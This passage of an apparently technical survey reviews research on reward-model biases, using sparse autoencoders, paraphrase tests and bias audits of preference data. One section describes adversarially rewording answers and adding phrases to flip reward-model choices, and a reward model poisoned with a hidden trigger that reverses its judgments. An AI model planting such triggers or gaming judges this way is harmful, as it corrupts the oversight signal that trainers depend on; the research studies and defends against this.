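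Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answer pairs can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The reason is that the result depends on the policy's starting point. In the standard theory of RLHF, the tuned policy gives answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

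where π₀ is the policy before tuning, R is the reward, and β sets how closely training keeps the policy to its starting point.

In an invented example with β = 1, padded answers have a reward of 3, overconfident answers 2 and honest answers 1. A repair lowers the reward for padded answers to 0. One policy starts with 50% padded, 49% honest and 1% overconfident answers. After tuning, 70% of its answers are honest with the repair, compared with 12% without it. Another policy starts with 50% padded, 10% honest and 40% overconfident answers. After tuning, 79% of its answers are overconfident with the repair, compared with 22% without it. The reward model and the repair are the same for both policies, so any benchmark of fixed pairs would give the same score in both cases.

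A re-test of a published length correction shows how a fixed test can mislead. With all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model picking the best answer compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before. BiasReducer's covariances also pool answers from different prompts, so its length edits need to be checked within each prompt too.

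To catch substitution, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tuning at least two different policies, or selecting among their answers, and reporting changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 earlier works on reducing bias and found that none provides enough evidence to rule substitution out. BiasReducer comes close, with two policies and results for quality, length and sycophancy, but not confidence. Liu and colleagues also instructed the judge to mark unsupported confidence, but they don't report the marks. If they still have them, they could check for the shift that the length penalty seems to have caused without another experiment.

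## What preference training strengthens inside a language model

Lamparth and colleagues showed that a repaired reward model can still produce a worse policy. Researchers can look for such changes directly by attaching an SAE to the policy. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and trained a small adapter network to turn the model's SAE features up or down until the model fitted a set of preferences. The features the adapter changes then describe what the preferences reward. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the preferences reward style more than qualities such as honesty and safety. Earlier studies tackled an easier problem, in which the researchers already knew what the reward contained.

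### Recovering a known reward

In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tuned Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to write positive film reviews. In one experiment, a lookup table gave each word a sentiment value between −4 and +4, averaged over ten people's ratings, and a text's reward was the scaled sum of its words' values. In another, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. After tuning with the classifier, 21 of 50 described features concerned opinions about films, compared with 13 of 50 before tuning. With samples this small, the difference is less than two standard errors, and the film-review samples had probably skewed the descriptions used for the counts. The researchers wrote that the counts could not show whether the model had properly learned the reward.

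*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), by several of the same researchers, used probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from a model's activations. The researchers tuned three small models on the word values and trained SAEs on the five layers whose weights had changed most. They then wrote sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They took the distance between the feature activations for "great" and "okay" as the model's implicit reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as its implicit penalty for "awful". They trained a probe to predict these numbers from the features and compared its predictions with the original word values.

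The two rankings of words hardly matched. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they agree on half. It was 0.09 for the best model and 0.04 and 0.02 for the other two. At 0.09, the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. One model's probe rated "precious" at −0.8, although the word's true value is +2.7. The probes got the sign right for 76–92% of words, but the researchers had supplied the sign by making the distances for negative words negative.

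Probes distinguished rewarded from penalised text at least 99.8% of the time on two further tasks, one using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and one rewarding toxic answers. This is weak evidence about training, because a language model can probably distinguish friendly from toxic text before it receives any feedback. The word-value test used a probe with random weights as its baseline. A probe on the untuned model would have been a better comparison, since only differences between the tuned and untuned models can come from the feedback.

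Ablation gave modest support. When the researchers zeroed the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the word-value task, the average reward of the models' answers fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and did not change in the third. The researchers could see how much of the true reward the method had missed because they knew what it was, which is not the case when the preferences come from a real dataset.

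### An adapter that edits features

Ferrao and colleagues used the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and a public SAE with 65,536 features on its twelfth layer. For each token, the adapter reads the vector x that the SAE also takes as input and returns one number v for each feature, positive to turn it up and negative to turn it down. If f stands for the features' original activities and D for the decoder's matrix, the model continues with

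f′ = max(0, f + v), x′ = x + D(f′ − f).

In the invented example from the first section, x was (2.1, 0.9, 1.2), and the feature for numbered lists had an activity of 2.0 and the direction (1, 0, 1). If the adapter adds 0.5 to that activity, x becomes (2.6, 0.9, 1.7). Unlike SteerRM, this method keeps the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors alone do not disturb the model.

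A penalty during training discourages the adapter from changing many features, and the final version changes 95 per token on average. The adapter has about 150 million weights, too many to read, so the analysis relies on which features it changes.

### How SimPO trains on preference pairs

The training objective is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed as a simpler alternative to DPO. It first computes how probable the policy finds each answer, as an average per token:

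s(y) = (1 / number of tokens in y) × ln π(y | p),

where π(y | p) is the probability that the policy would write answer y to prompt p. Without the division, long answers would look improbable simply because every extra token lowers the total. The loss for a pair is then

loss = −ln σ(β × (s(preferred) − s(rejected)) − γ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with s as the reward, a scale β, and a margin γ by which the preferred answer's scaled reward should exceed the rejected answer's. Ferrao and colleagues set β to 10 and γ to 5. If the preferred answer averages −0.8 and the rejected one −1.0, the bracket is 10 × 0.2 − 5 = −3 and the loss is 3.05. Widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. DPO also compares the policy with a copy from before tuning, which discourages the policy from moving far from that copy. SimPO does not use this copy, which saves memory but removes that restraint.

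A model that gave both answers the same average would have a loss of 5.01. The figures below are for held-out pairs.

| Gemma 2 2B | Loss |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6.99 |
| Best fixed edit, identical for every token | 5.39 |
| Adapter that may not change style features | 3.90 |
| Adapter | 2.58 |
| Ordinary SimPO, all weights tuned | 2.19 |

The adapter performed fairly close to ordinary tuning, and the fixed edit did much worse. Meeting these preferences evidently requires different changes in different contexts, which a list of the most-used features cannot show.

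### Style features against alignment features

To interpret the adapter's changes, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V3, read published descriptions of the features. For each one, it judged separately whether the feature concerned style (including punctuation, capital letters, spacing, lists, headings, length and formality) and whether it concerned alignment (including ethics, honesty, flattery, harm, bias and refusals). One of the researchers labelled 300 descriptions for each question without seeing DeepSeek's answers. The team repeated the exercise for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

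| Model | Group | DeepSeek's choices that the person agreed with | Person's choices that DeepSeek found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Style | 93% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alignment | 55% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Style | 82% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Alignment | 53% | 71% |

The smaller model's style group is mostly correct, but almost half of each alignment group may be misclassified. This check also tested only how the descriptions were sorted. The descriptions had no fidelity scores, so how well they fit the features is unknown.

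Ferrao and colleagues then prevented the adapter from changing one group of features at a time. Blocking the style features raised the 2B model's loss from 2.58 to 3.90. They write that the optimiser struggled without these features, so they seem to have retrained the adapter with the group blocked. Per feature, blocking style raised the loss 36.8 times as much as blocking alignment in the 2B model, and 4.8 times as much in the 9B model. Given the sizes of the two groups, the 2B ratio implies that blocking every alignment feature raised the loss by only about 0.03. If the wrongly sorted features had no effect, the ratios would fall to 21.7 and 3.1, so such sorting errors do not explain the result.

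The smaller model's ratio may largely reflect how active its style features are. On three benchmarks, these features accounted for 46–53% of all feature activity in the 2B model before tuning and 16–21% in the 9B model. Blocking features that account for half the activity removes many of the adapter's options, whatever those features represent, and the per-feature ratio does not correct for this.

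Blocking the style features also hurt the adapter less than the ratio suggests. Training lowered the loss by 4.41 with every feature available and by 3.09 with the style group blocked, so 70% of the improvement remained. Some of that 70% may come from style features that DeepSeek missed, but these preferences cannot be only about style unless the missed features account for most of the improvement.

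### A problem with the first version

Ferrao and colleagues' September 2025 version used different evidence, comparing the features the adapter changed with those active in the original model. On prompts with their preferred answers, style's share was 25.1% among the changed features and 24.4% among those active in the original model. Alignment's share was 15.9% and 17.6%, respectively.

These figures are probably meaningless. In the revised version, Ferrao and colleagues write that they later found the September SAE had no published descriptions and switched to one that did. Yet the September analysis had descriptions for 99.8% of its features, and its check against a person gave exactly the same counts as the later check. The researchers had most likely matched one SAE's features with another's descriptions.

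The September numbers fit this explanation. If the labels are unrelated to the features, each group's share of the active features should be close to its share of all features. Style features made up 23.6% of all features and 24.4–25.3% of the active ones, while alignment features made up 17.1% of all features and 17.1–17.6% of the active ones. The ablation results come from the later SAE, so this problem does not affect them.

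### From the adapter to the data

No person chose between these answers, so the adapter's use of style features does not show that people prefer style. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's original labels, and Ferrao and colleagues used a version that a reward model had relabelled. The adapter can at most reflect that reward model's preferences. Movva and colleagues found preferences for formatting in human votes, which makes it plausible that people prefer style too, but that is separate evidence.

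The narrower claim that these labels reward style depends on what style is compared with. The ablations support the claim that style matters more than ethics, honesty and refusals on these prompts. They cannot show that it matters more than a correct and useful answer, because at least 59% of the features belong to neither group and neither group's definition mentions accuracy, relevance or completeness. Most prompts in a general dataset may raise no ethical question, so features for ethics might have little effect even if the labels were ideal.

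Individual features are also hard to reconcile with their descriptions. In three sample answers, about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music from the 1920s, the adapter increased the same five features most. The feature it increased most each time was described as legal proceedings and evidence terms. Ferrao and colleagues interpret the five as a formatting mask that the adapter applies regardless of the prompt. Either the legal description is wrong or increasing the feature has an effect that the description doesn't cover.

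The answers were nearly unreadable. The answer about Broadway began "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers", and others contained stray markup and invented names. Blocking the style features restored most of the spaces. The 2B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 53% before tuning to 7% with the adapter, and the 9B model scored zero with the adapter. Ordinary SimPO tuning also reduced the 2B model's accuracy to 4%, so the adapter is not the only cause of the drop.

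The loss did not reveal this damage because it measures only the probability that the policy assigns to existing answers. An adapter can learn to separate preferred from rejected answers without learning to write like the preferred ones. A reader would be unlikely to say that its output had more style, so changing style features is not the same as moving the output towards the style that the labels favour.

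### Another layer and another answer

The layer also matters. Ferrao and colleagues tried layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of the 2B model and chose layer 12 because it gave the lowest loss, not because its features described the preferences best. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied layer 39 of the 9B model with a different version of UltraFeedback. They measured how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected answers and took the 50 features most strongly linked to each. GPT-5 mini sorted these and 50 random features into four categories.

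| Category | Linked to rejected answers | Linked to preferred answers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Structure accounts for 6% of the linked features and 12% of the random ones, which Wedgwood and colleagues contrast with Ferrao and colleagues' result. The two studies agree more than that contrast suggests, since neither found much sign of specific content or safety. Polite openings and filler phrases count as discourse in one study's classification scheme but have no clear place in the other's. Differences in layer, model and data could account for the rest of the disagreement.

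No person systematically checked these labels either, and some are hard to use. For example, a feature linked to rejected answers covers filler phrases that "request clarification", while one linked to preferred answers covers "clarification and intent-seeking phrases". Turning down features linked to rejected answers, chosen separately for each prompt, raised the 9B model's score from 4.39 to 5.02 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades the answers. The same change lowered its score from 21.1 to 20.0 on AlpacaEval, which uses a different automatic judge.

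It is still unknown whether ordinary tuning works by the same mechanism as the adapter. Ordinary tuning can change every layer, including in ways that no SAE feature represents, while the adapter can only act through one layer's features. Both made the model worse at mathematics, but this shared side effect doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Running the same SAE on the fully tuned model would show whether its style features had also become more active, provided that the SAE still reconstructed the tuned model's activations well.

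The adapter also needs a test with a known answer, which the word values provided in the Pythia experiments. Researchers could relabel UltraFeedback so that the more honest answer is always preferred, keep formatting equal within each pair, and train a new adapter. If the new adapter still relied mainly on style features, its choice of features would reflect the method more than the preferences.

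## Features that predict reward without being its cause

A feature that is more active in high-reward texts may respond to what makes them good, or to something good texts merely tend to have, such as greater length. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they looked for features of good reasoning. Their own checks undermined the result, and most of those checks take few enough resources to include in any audit.

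### Good reasoning or a finished solution

One study used a public collection of texts from GRPO training, in which a language model reasons about a problem, marks where its reasoning ends and gives an answer. Each text has a reward between −1 and 3. The researchers took 1,000 texts with rewards of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 as bad reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1 8B's layer 22 activations for these texts. The reward affected only the choice of texts, not the SAE's training loss.

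They measured how well the features separated the two groups with the silhouette score. For each text, let a be the average distance to texts in the same group and b the average distance to texts in the other group. The score is the average of

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

The separation score is close to 0 when the groups overlap and close to 1 when they are far apart. It was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. Nagilla and colleagues then kept only the features that each separated the groups on their own and projected them with UMAP, a method for visualising data with many dimensions, and the score rose to 0.79.

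The researchers chose features that separated these 2,000 texts, then measured the separation on the same texts, so the result is less impressive than it looks. They acknowledge this, and they also tested whether simple classifiers could tell the groups apart from the text alone. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of words and phrases | 0.84 |
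| The same, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

The word-frequency classifier scored 0.75 on a separate set of held-out texts. Good texts are much longer than bad ones, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453. They are also more likely to contain a boxed answer (99% compared with 69%) and to close their reasoning section (100% compared with 83%). Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect solution completeness, meaning whether the text contains a finished, well-formed answer.

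The three structural cues may explain some of the 0.84, but their AUC has an uncertainty of ±0.20, which is too wide to show how much. A boxed answer appears in 99% of the good texts but also in 69% of the bad ones, so a rule that looked only for the box would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.99 − 0.69)/2 = 0.65. The word-frequency classifier did almost as well with the answer formatting removed, so vocabulary must also distinguish the groups. The good texts may also come from easier problems, which would be another confound. GRPO produces several answers to each problem, so comparing good and bad answers to the same problem would control for difficulty.

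None of these classifiers used the SAE's features, so the link between the features and completeness is indirect. Nagilla and colleagues could have tested it by removing the final answers from good texts and measuring the features again. Completeness is a fair reason for a high reward, since an unfinished solution has not solved the problem, but it would be a mistake to label a completeness feature as a reasoning feature.

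In their last control, Nagilla and colleagues used a public SAE from Llama Scope, trained on ordinary text. None of its features separated the groups well enough to pass the selection step, and even the 50 features that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02 after the same projection. The separation therefore required an SAE trained on the selected texts, which suggests overfitting. Alternatively, the public SAE may have been trained on too little mathematical reasoning to learn the relevant features. They say that an SAE trained on reasoning texts of every reward level would help decide between these explanations.

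Two readable features remained. One responds to mathematical notation, such as "matrix" and "theta", and the other to words such as "formula" and "remember", along with common function words. Nagilla and colleagues did not ablate either feature and do not claim that either causes good reasoning.

### How a length difference creates a false feature

An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "therefore", and every 100 words of text have a 20% chance of containing it, whether the reasoning is right or wrong. Good texts have 1,200 words and bad ones 400. The chance that the feature is active somewhere in a text is

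- good texts: 1 − 0.8¹² = 93%
- bad texts: 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

A language model asked to describe the feature would get mostly long, correct derivations as examples and might label it "careful logical deduction". But among 1,200-word texts, the feature is active in 93% of both good and bad ones. If a reward model scored these texts only on whether the answer was right, ablating the feature would not change their rewards.

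SAEs may be especially likely to pick up such cues. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training penalty on total feature activity. If feature directions are perpendicular and the penalty has weight λ, each activity shrinks by λ/2, stopping at zero. Suppose the word "therefore" adds a component of strength 3 in one direction, while reasoning, which can take many forms, adds a component of 0.5 in each of 36 directions. The two contributions are equally large, since √(36 × 0.5²) = 3. With λ = 1.2, the word keeps an activity of 2.4, but every component of the reasoning drops to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

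They also tested features that earlier methods would have called reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of its most activating words into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded. This range includes small effects and features that responded to only one of several kinds of insertion. In the 14 main combinations, 23–66% of features showed a large effect.

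Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had not responded. Gemini 3 Pro wrote ordinary text that activated them and paraphrased reasoning so that it no longer activated them. Ma and colleagues judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. The test is strict because the model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples, and a feature could fail even if it usually tracked reasoning. The passages used to select the features were only 64 tokens long, which is short for an argument. Still, the results are a good reason not to call something a reasoning feature just because it is more active in reasoning texts.

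### Choices that reverse when the wording changes

Paraphrasing can also test a reward model directly, because rewording that preserves meaning should not change the model's choice. *reWordBench* (2025) found that small meaning-preserving changes could push strong reward models well below chance accuracy. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used SAEs to look for the features responsible for this instability.

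The researchers tested four reward models on pairs where each model had initially made the right choice. In one condition, they used the reward's gradient to find the five most influential tokens in each answer and had GPT-4o paraphrase the text there. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the choice reversed. In another condition, they added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. The fourth reward model had been trained on poisoned data so that a hidden trigger in the prompt would reverse its choices.

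On Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, paraphrasing reversed 31–53% of the choices, depending on the model, and the added phrases reversed 27–76%. The trigger reversed 93% of the poisoned model's choices. The paraphrase figures measure vulnerability to a deliberate search for rewordings that reverse the choice, so ordinary rewording would reverse fewer choices. The added phrases also change more than the wording, because a warning that an answer may be harmful is a new claim, even if a good judge would ignore it.

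To find unstable features, the researchers measured how much each feature's activity differed between the two answers, before and after the change. A feature is unstable if this difference changes a lot, such as from 0.1 to 3.0, and stable if it changes little, such as from 2.0 to 1.9. The researchers then used small classifiers to recognise altered pairs. For paraphrases and Skywork's Llama model, a classifier using SAE features was 94.6% accurate, compared with 50.9% for one using the raw activations.

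Some of that accuracy came from recognising GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the improvement over guessing halved. The result was still much better than the 53.5% for raw activations.

Suppressing the 200 most unstable features helped less. On paraphrased pairs, it restored 29.5% of the Skywork model's reversed choices, but it also turned 14.2% of the model's correct choices on unaltered pairs into errors. If unaltered pairs outnumber reversed ones by more than about two to one, the edit introduces more errors than it fixes. The model's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 87.0 to 81.4, and its accuracy on precise instructions fell from 61.2% to 40.0%. These features evidently carry information that is useful for other tasks, even though they are unreliable under paraphrase.

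The researchers also suppressed 200 random features in the poisoned model. The table shows the share of reversed choices that each edit restored.

| Change | Unstable features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Added phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Planted trigger | 95.1% | 14.1% |

For paraphrases, the selected features had almost the same effect as random ones, probably because the search stopped as soon as a choice reversed. That left many pairs so close to a tie that almost any disturbance could reverse them again. For the planted trigger, selecting the features clearly mattered. Without the random features for comparison, a reader could have taken all three results as evidence that the method had found the cause.

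A second method leaves the activations alone and adds a learned correction, a weighted sum of the SAE features, to the reward. The correction is trained to restore reversed choices and stay near zero on unaltered pairs. For the Skywork model, it restored 81.3% of the choices that added phrases had reversed, and 68.7% when the phrases were new. The model's RewardBench 2 score hardly changed. The correction restored only 20.5% of the choices that paraphrasing had reversed. It did better on paraphrased answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, restoring 52–82% across the four models, but each of those tests had fewer than 60 pairs.

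The SAE contributed only part of this success. In the poisoned model, a correction based on SAE features restored 92.0% of the choices reversed by added phrases, while one based on raw activations restored 74.9%. Retraining also helped in *reWordBench*, where training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved its loss of accuracy on difficult chat questions.

### Controls for an audit

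Each of the following controls addresses a different way in which a feature can mislead.

| Control | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs that differ in one quality | Does the feature respond to that quality? | A second difference within the pairs |
| Length matching | Is the feature more active only because there is more text? | Other qualities that accompany good answers |
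| Held-out data | Does the result hold for new texts and a new rewriter? | A confound present in both datasets |
| Ablation, with random features for comparison | Does the reward depend on the feature? | A wrong description of the feature |
| Rewriting an answer to add or remove a quality | Does the reward depend on the quality? | Unintended changes from the rewriting |

SteerRM's pairs with and without Markdown are a good template for the first control, because they keep every word the same. Length needs a control too. On Fein and colleagues' mathematics problems, DeBERTa did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers had similar lengths, but it chose the right answer much more often when that answer was expanded. If the right answers in an audit happened to be longer, DeBERTa would have appeared to recognise correct mathematics.

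In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) edited SAE features in reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, and compared their edit with a random one. They looked for features whose activity differed between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. Their method replaces a feature's activity with each of its typical values and averages the resulting rewards, weighted by how often each value occurs. For example, if a step would score 0.9 with the feature active and 0.6 without it, and the feature is active on 20% of steps, the adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, whether or not the feature was active on that step.

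Adjusting the chosen features lowered the scores of wrong but highly rated steps by about 0.04, while adjusting random features changed almost nothing. Using the adjusted scores to choose solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on a set of competition problems and from 77.9% to 79.5% on school mathematics. These results are good evidence that the features affect the scores, but they do not show that the features represent style, as Song and colleagues assume, because the selection of features never separated style from content.

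Rewriting a text to change one quality tests the quality itself and needs no SAE, but language models rarely change only that quality. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews, adding typos only to those whose first word began with a vowel. One review with added typos had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

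Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same kind of double rewriting for their five suspect qualities. Reber and colleagues prove that this method estimates the average effect correctly if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and their influence on the reward does not depend on the quality being tested. If lengthening an answer adds facts and shortening it removes them, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of those facts. For the reward models they tested, including FsfairX, simple averages gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. The method is also inexpensive, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

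Ablation and rewriting are most informative together. A researcher could rewrite answers to add the quality a feature is thought to represent, measure how much the reward rises, then ablate the feature and check whether the rise disappears while other rewards stay the same. That result would be evidence that the feature affects the reward and that its description is accurate.

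## Whether the audits found biases that other tests had missed

Seven months before Movva and colleagues released their audit of Arena, *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found without an SAE that Arena's voters preferred toxic answers to refusals. Most of the audits' other main findings also had precedents.

| | Finding | Audit | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovered | Longer answers win | Movva and colleagues | Counts of how often the longer answer won |
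| Rediscovered | Headings, lists and bold type win | Movva and colleagues | RM-Bench and other format tests from 2024 |
| Rediscovered | Direct, relevant answers win | Movva and colleagues | *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* |
| Rediscovered | Conceding to the user raises reward | GPT-J audit | Research on sycophancy from 2023 |
| Sharpened | Admitting ignorance lowers reward | GPT-J audit | Bai and colleagues' list of worst errors, 2022 |
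| Sharpened | Arena's voters reject refusals | Movva and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues, 2024; Zeng and colleagues, 2025 |
| Apparently new | Web addresses lower reward | GPT-J audit | None, and Bai and colleagues had the impression that workers liked links |
| Apparently new | "Thank you. No problem!" raises reward | GPT-J audit | None |
| Apparently new | Mentions of sustainability lose | Movva and colleagues | None |

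Rediscovering known biases is mainly useful as a check on the audit method. An audit that missed the preference for Markdown would be hard to trust to find subtler biases, and Movva and colleagues present the preferences for formatting and directness as validating their method. But a method can find the best-known biases and still miss many others.

The SAE made the finding about refusals more precise. EvalTree had traced the voters' preference to a group of prompts, while Movva and colleagues used an SAE feature to pick out individual votes to flip. The GPT-J audit added similar precision for admissions of ignorance by measuring how much of the penalty passed through one feature.

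Among the apparently new findings, the penalty for web addresses has held up best. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), a different group from the one behind *Patterning in Practice*, had language models add a link to answers and scored both versions with Skywork's second-generation Llama reward model. Over 512 varied prompts, the link lowered the reward by 0.84 on average, enough to cut an answer's odds of winning by more than half. On 64 requests for how-to guides, the drop was only 0.10, within the margin of error. Skywork's model led RewardBench 2 at the time, so weakness in the reward model does not fully explain the penalty. The penalty may be partly deserved, though, because a language model that has to add a link to a finished answer may well invent one.

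The evidence for the other two biases is weaker. The reward for "Thank you. No problem!" was found using invented prompts and a single reward model. The sustainability penalty is clear in the votes, but Movva and colleagues did not test whether a reward model learns it. Other methods also had little time to find it, since the dataset came out in the same year as the audit.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

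The closest to a direct test is Movva and colleagues' comparison of WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a method by Findeis and colleagues. Like WIMHF, ICAI doesn't start from a list of suspected biases. It shows a language model individual preference pairs and asks it to propose principles that would explain the choices. It then groups similar principles and ranks them by having a language model apply them to the data.

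For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues ran both methods and took the ten strongest features from each method. They counted how many features were statistically significant predictors of the votes, controlling for answer length. They tested each method's features separately and also put all twenty in one regression, where a feature counts only if it helps predict the votes beyond what the other nineteen already predict.

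| Dataset | WIMHF, separately | ICAI, separately | WIMHF, jointly | ICAI, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF does much better than ICAI overall, but on PKU-SafeRLHF the two methods tie when their features are tested separately, and ICAI wins 8 to 4 when they are fitted jointly. The two lists of features probably overlap because that dataset is almost entirely about safety. When two features describe the same quality, a joint regression tends to assign the effect to the one that measures it more accurately.

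Measurement accuracy also affects the rest of the count. For ICAI, a language model read the principles and judged which answer fitted each one better, while WIMHF apparently used SAE activations as the features in its regression. In a simple regression, the test statistic is roughly the correlation between a feature and the votes, multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, a quality that has a correlation of 0.04 with the votes gets a statistic of 0.04 × 100 = 4, well above the usual threshold of about 2. If a language model's judgments of that quality correlate at only 0.4 with the quality itself, and the errors are random, the correlation with the votes falls to 0.016 and the statistic to 1.6, so the preference is no longer counted.

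ICAI counts a principle if its wording predicts the votes, while WIMHF counts a feature if its numerical value does, whether or not its description would. Many of WIMHF's descriptions fit their features only loosely, so some of its 43 features might no longer predict the votes if a language model had to judge them from their descriptions. Testing both lists with the same language model would settle this.

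A count also gives every significant feature the same weight. Arena's 31-point penalty for refusals counts once, and so does ICAI's principle about addressing the request with "creativity and clarity", which a developer would find hard to act on. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it is better to compare how useful the findings are. None of ICAI's ten principles for Arena covered unsafe answers or Markdown, and on Community Alignment it missed the penalties for sustainability and luxury. These omissions are a stronger argument for WIMHF than the totals, although a longer list of principles might have included some of the missing topics. Movva and colleagues regard the methods as complementary because ICAI tends to find broad principles and WIMHF specific patterns.

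### EvalTree sorts the prompts

EvalTree looks for groups of prompts on which a model does badly. A language model describes the ability each prompt tests, and an embedding model turns these descriptions into vectors. A clustering algorithm repeatedly splits the prompts into smaller groups until each prompt is in its own group. A language model then names every group, starting from the smallest.

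For Arena, Zeng and colleagues ranked 64 language models by Elo rating within each group and looked for groups where strong models ranked unexpectedly low. In one group, two small open models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The researchers read that group's prompts and found many toxic requests, where voters tended to choose the model that complied.

The group's generated name was about "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", which gave no hint of the problem. People noticed the group because of its strange ranking and worked out the cause by reading. Movva and colleagues' feature was easier to interpret because its description mentioned refusals.

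EvalTree could find the bias against refusals because models differ in how often they refuse, so the bias changes their rankings. It would be unlikely to find the sustainability penalty in Community Alignment, where most answers came from one model and there are no rankings to change. WIMHF's weakness, by contrast, is that it ignores the prompts.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can also test a reward model on every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

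The reward models disagreed with each other more than one might expect of models trained for the same purpose. They also tended to give common words higher rewards. The researchers compared the models' rankings with one based on 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made between things, people and concepts. The models' rankings had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with each other. One of the largest gaps was for "Black people", which the visitors ranked around 203rd out of more than 7,000 items and the reward models ranked 6,591st on average.

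Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful text may have led the reward models to give low scores to any mention of certain groups. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and a phrase on its own gives a reward model no context. Movva and colleagues also question how far results from such a prompt extend to ordinary conversations. Still, the low scores may be a serious bias, and none of the SAE audits reported it.

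A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), used 54 versions of the prompt and word lists that psychologists had sorted by theme. Reward models built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom. On average, five of the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens were about relationships and none were about achievement. For the Llama models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

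The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. It also appeared when they trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. An audit of the preference data could not find this bias, because the data did not cause it. An SAE on the reward model might find it, but SAFER and SteerRM looked only for features related to safety or markup.

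### Searches that a language model runs

One reader of the GPT-J audit had suggested simply reading high-scoring answers and testing guesses about why they scored well. Wang and colleagues automated nearly the same method. They chose 20 topics, such as medical advice and conspiracy theories, and generated prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts, and another language model read the answers and their rewards and proposed qualities that might explain the scores.

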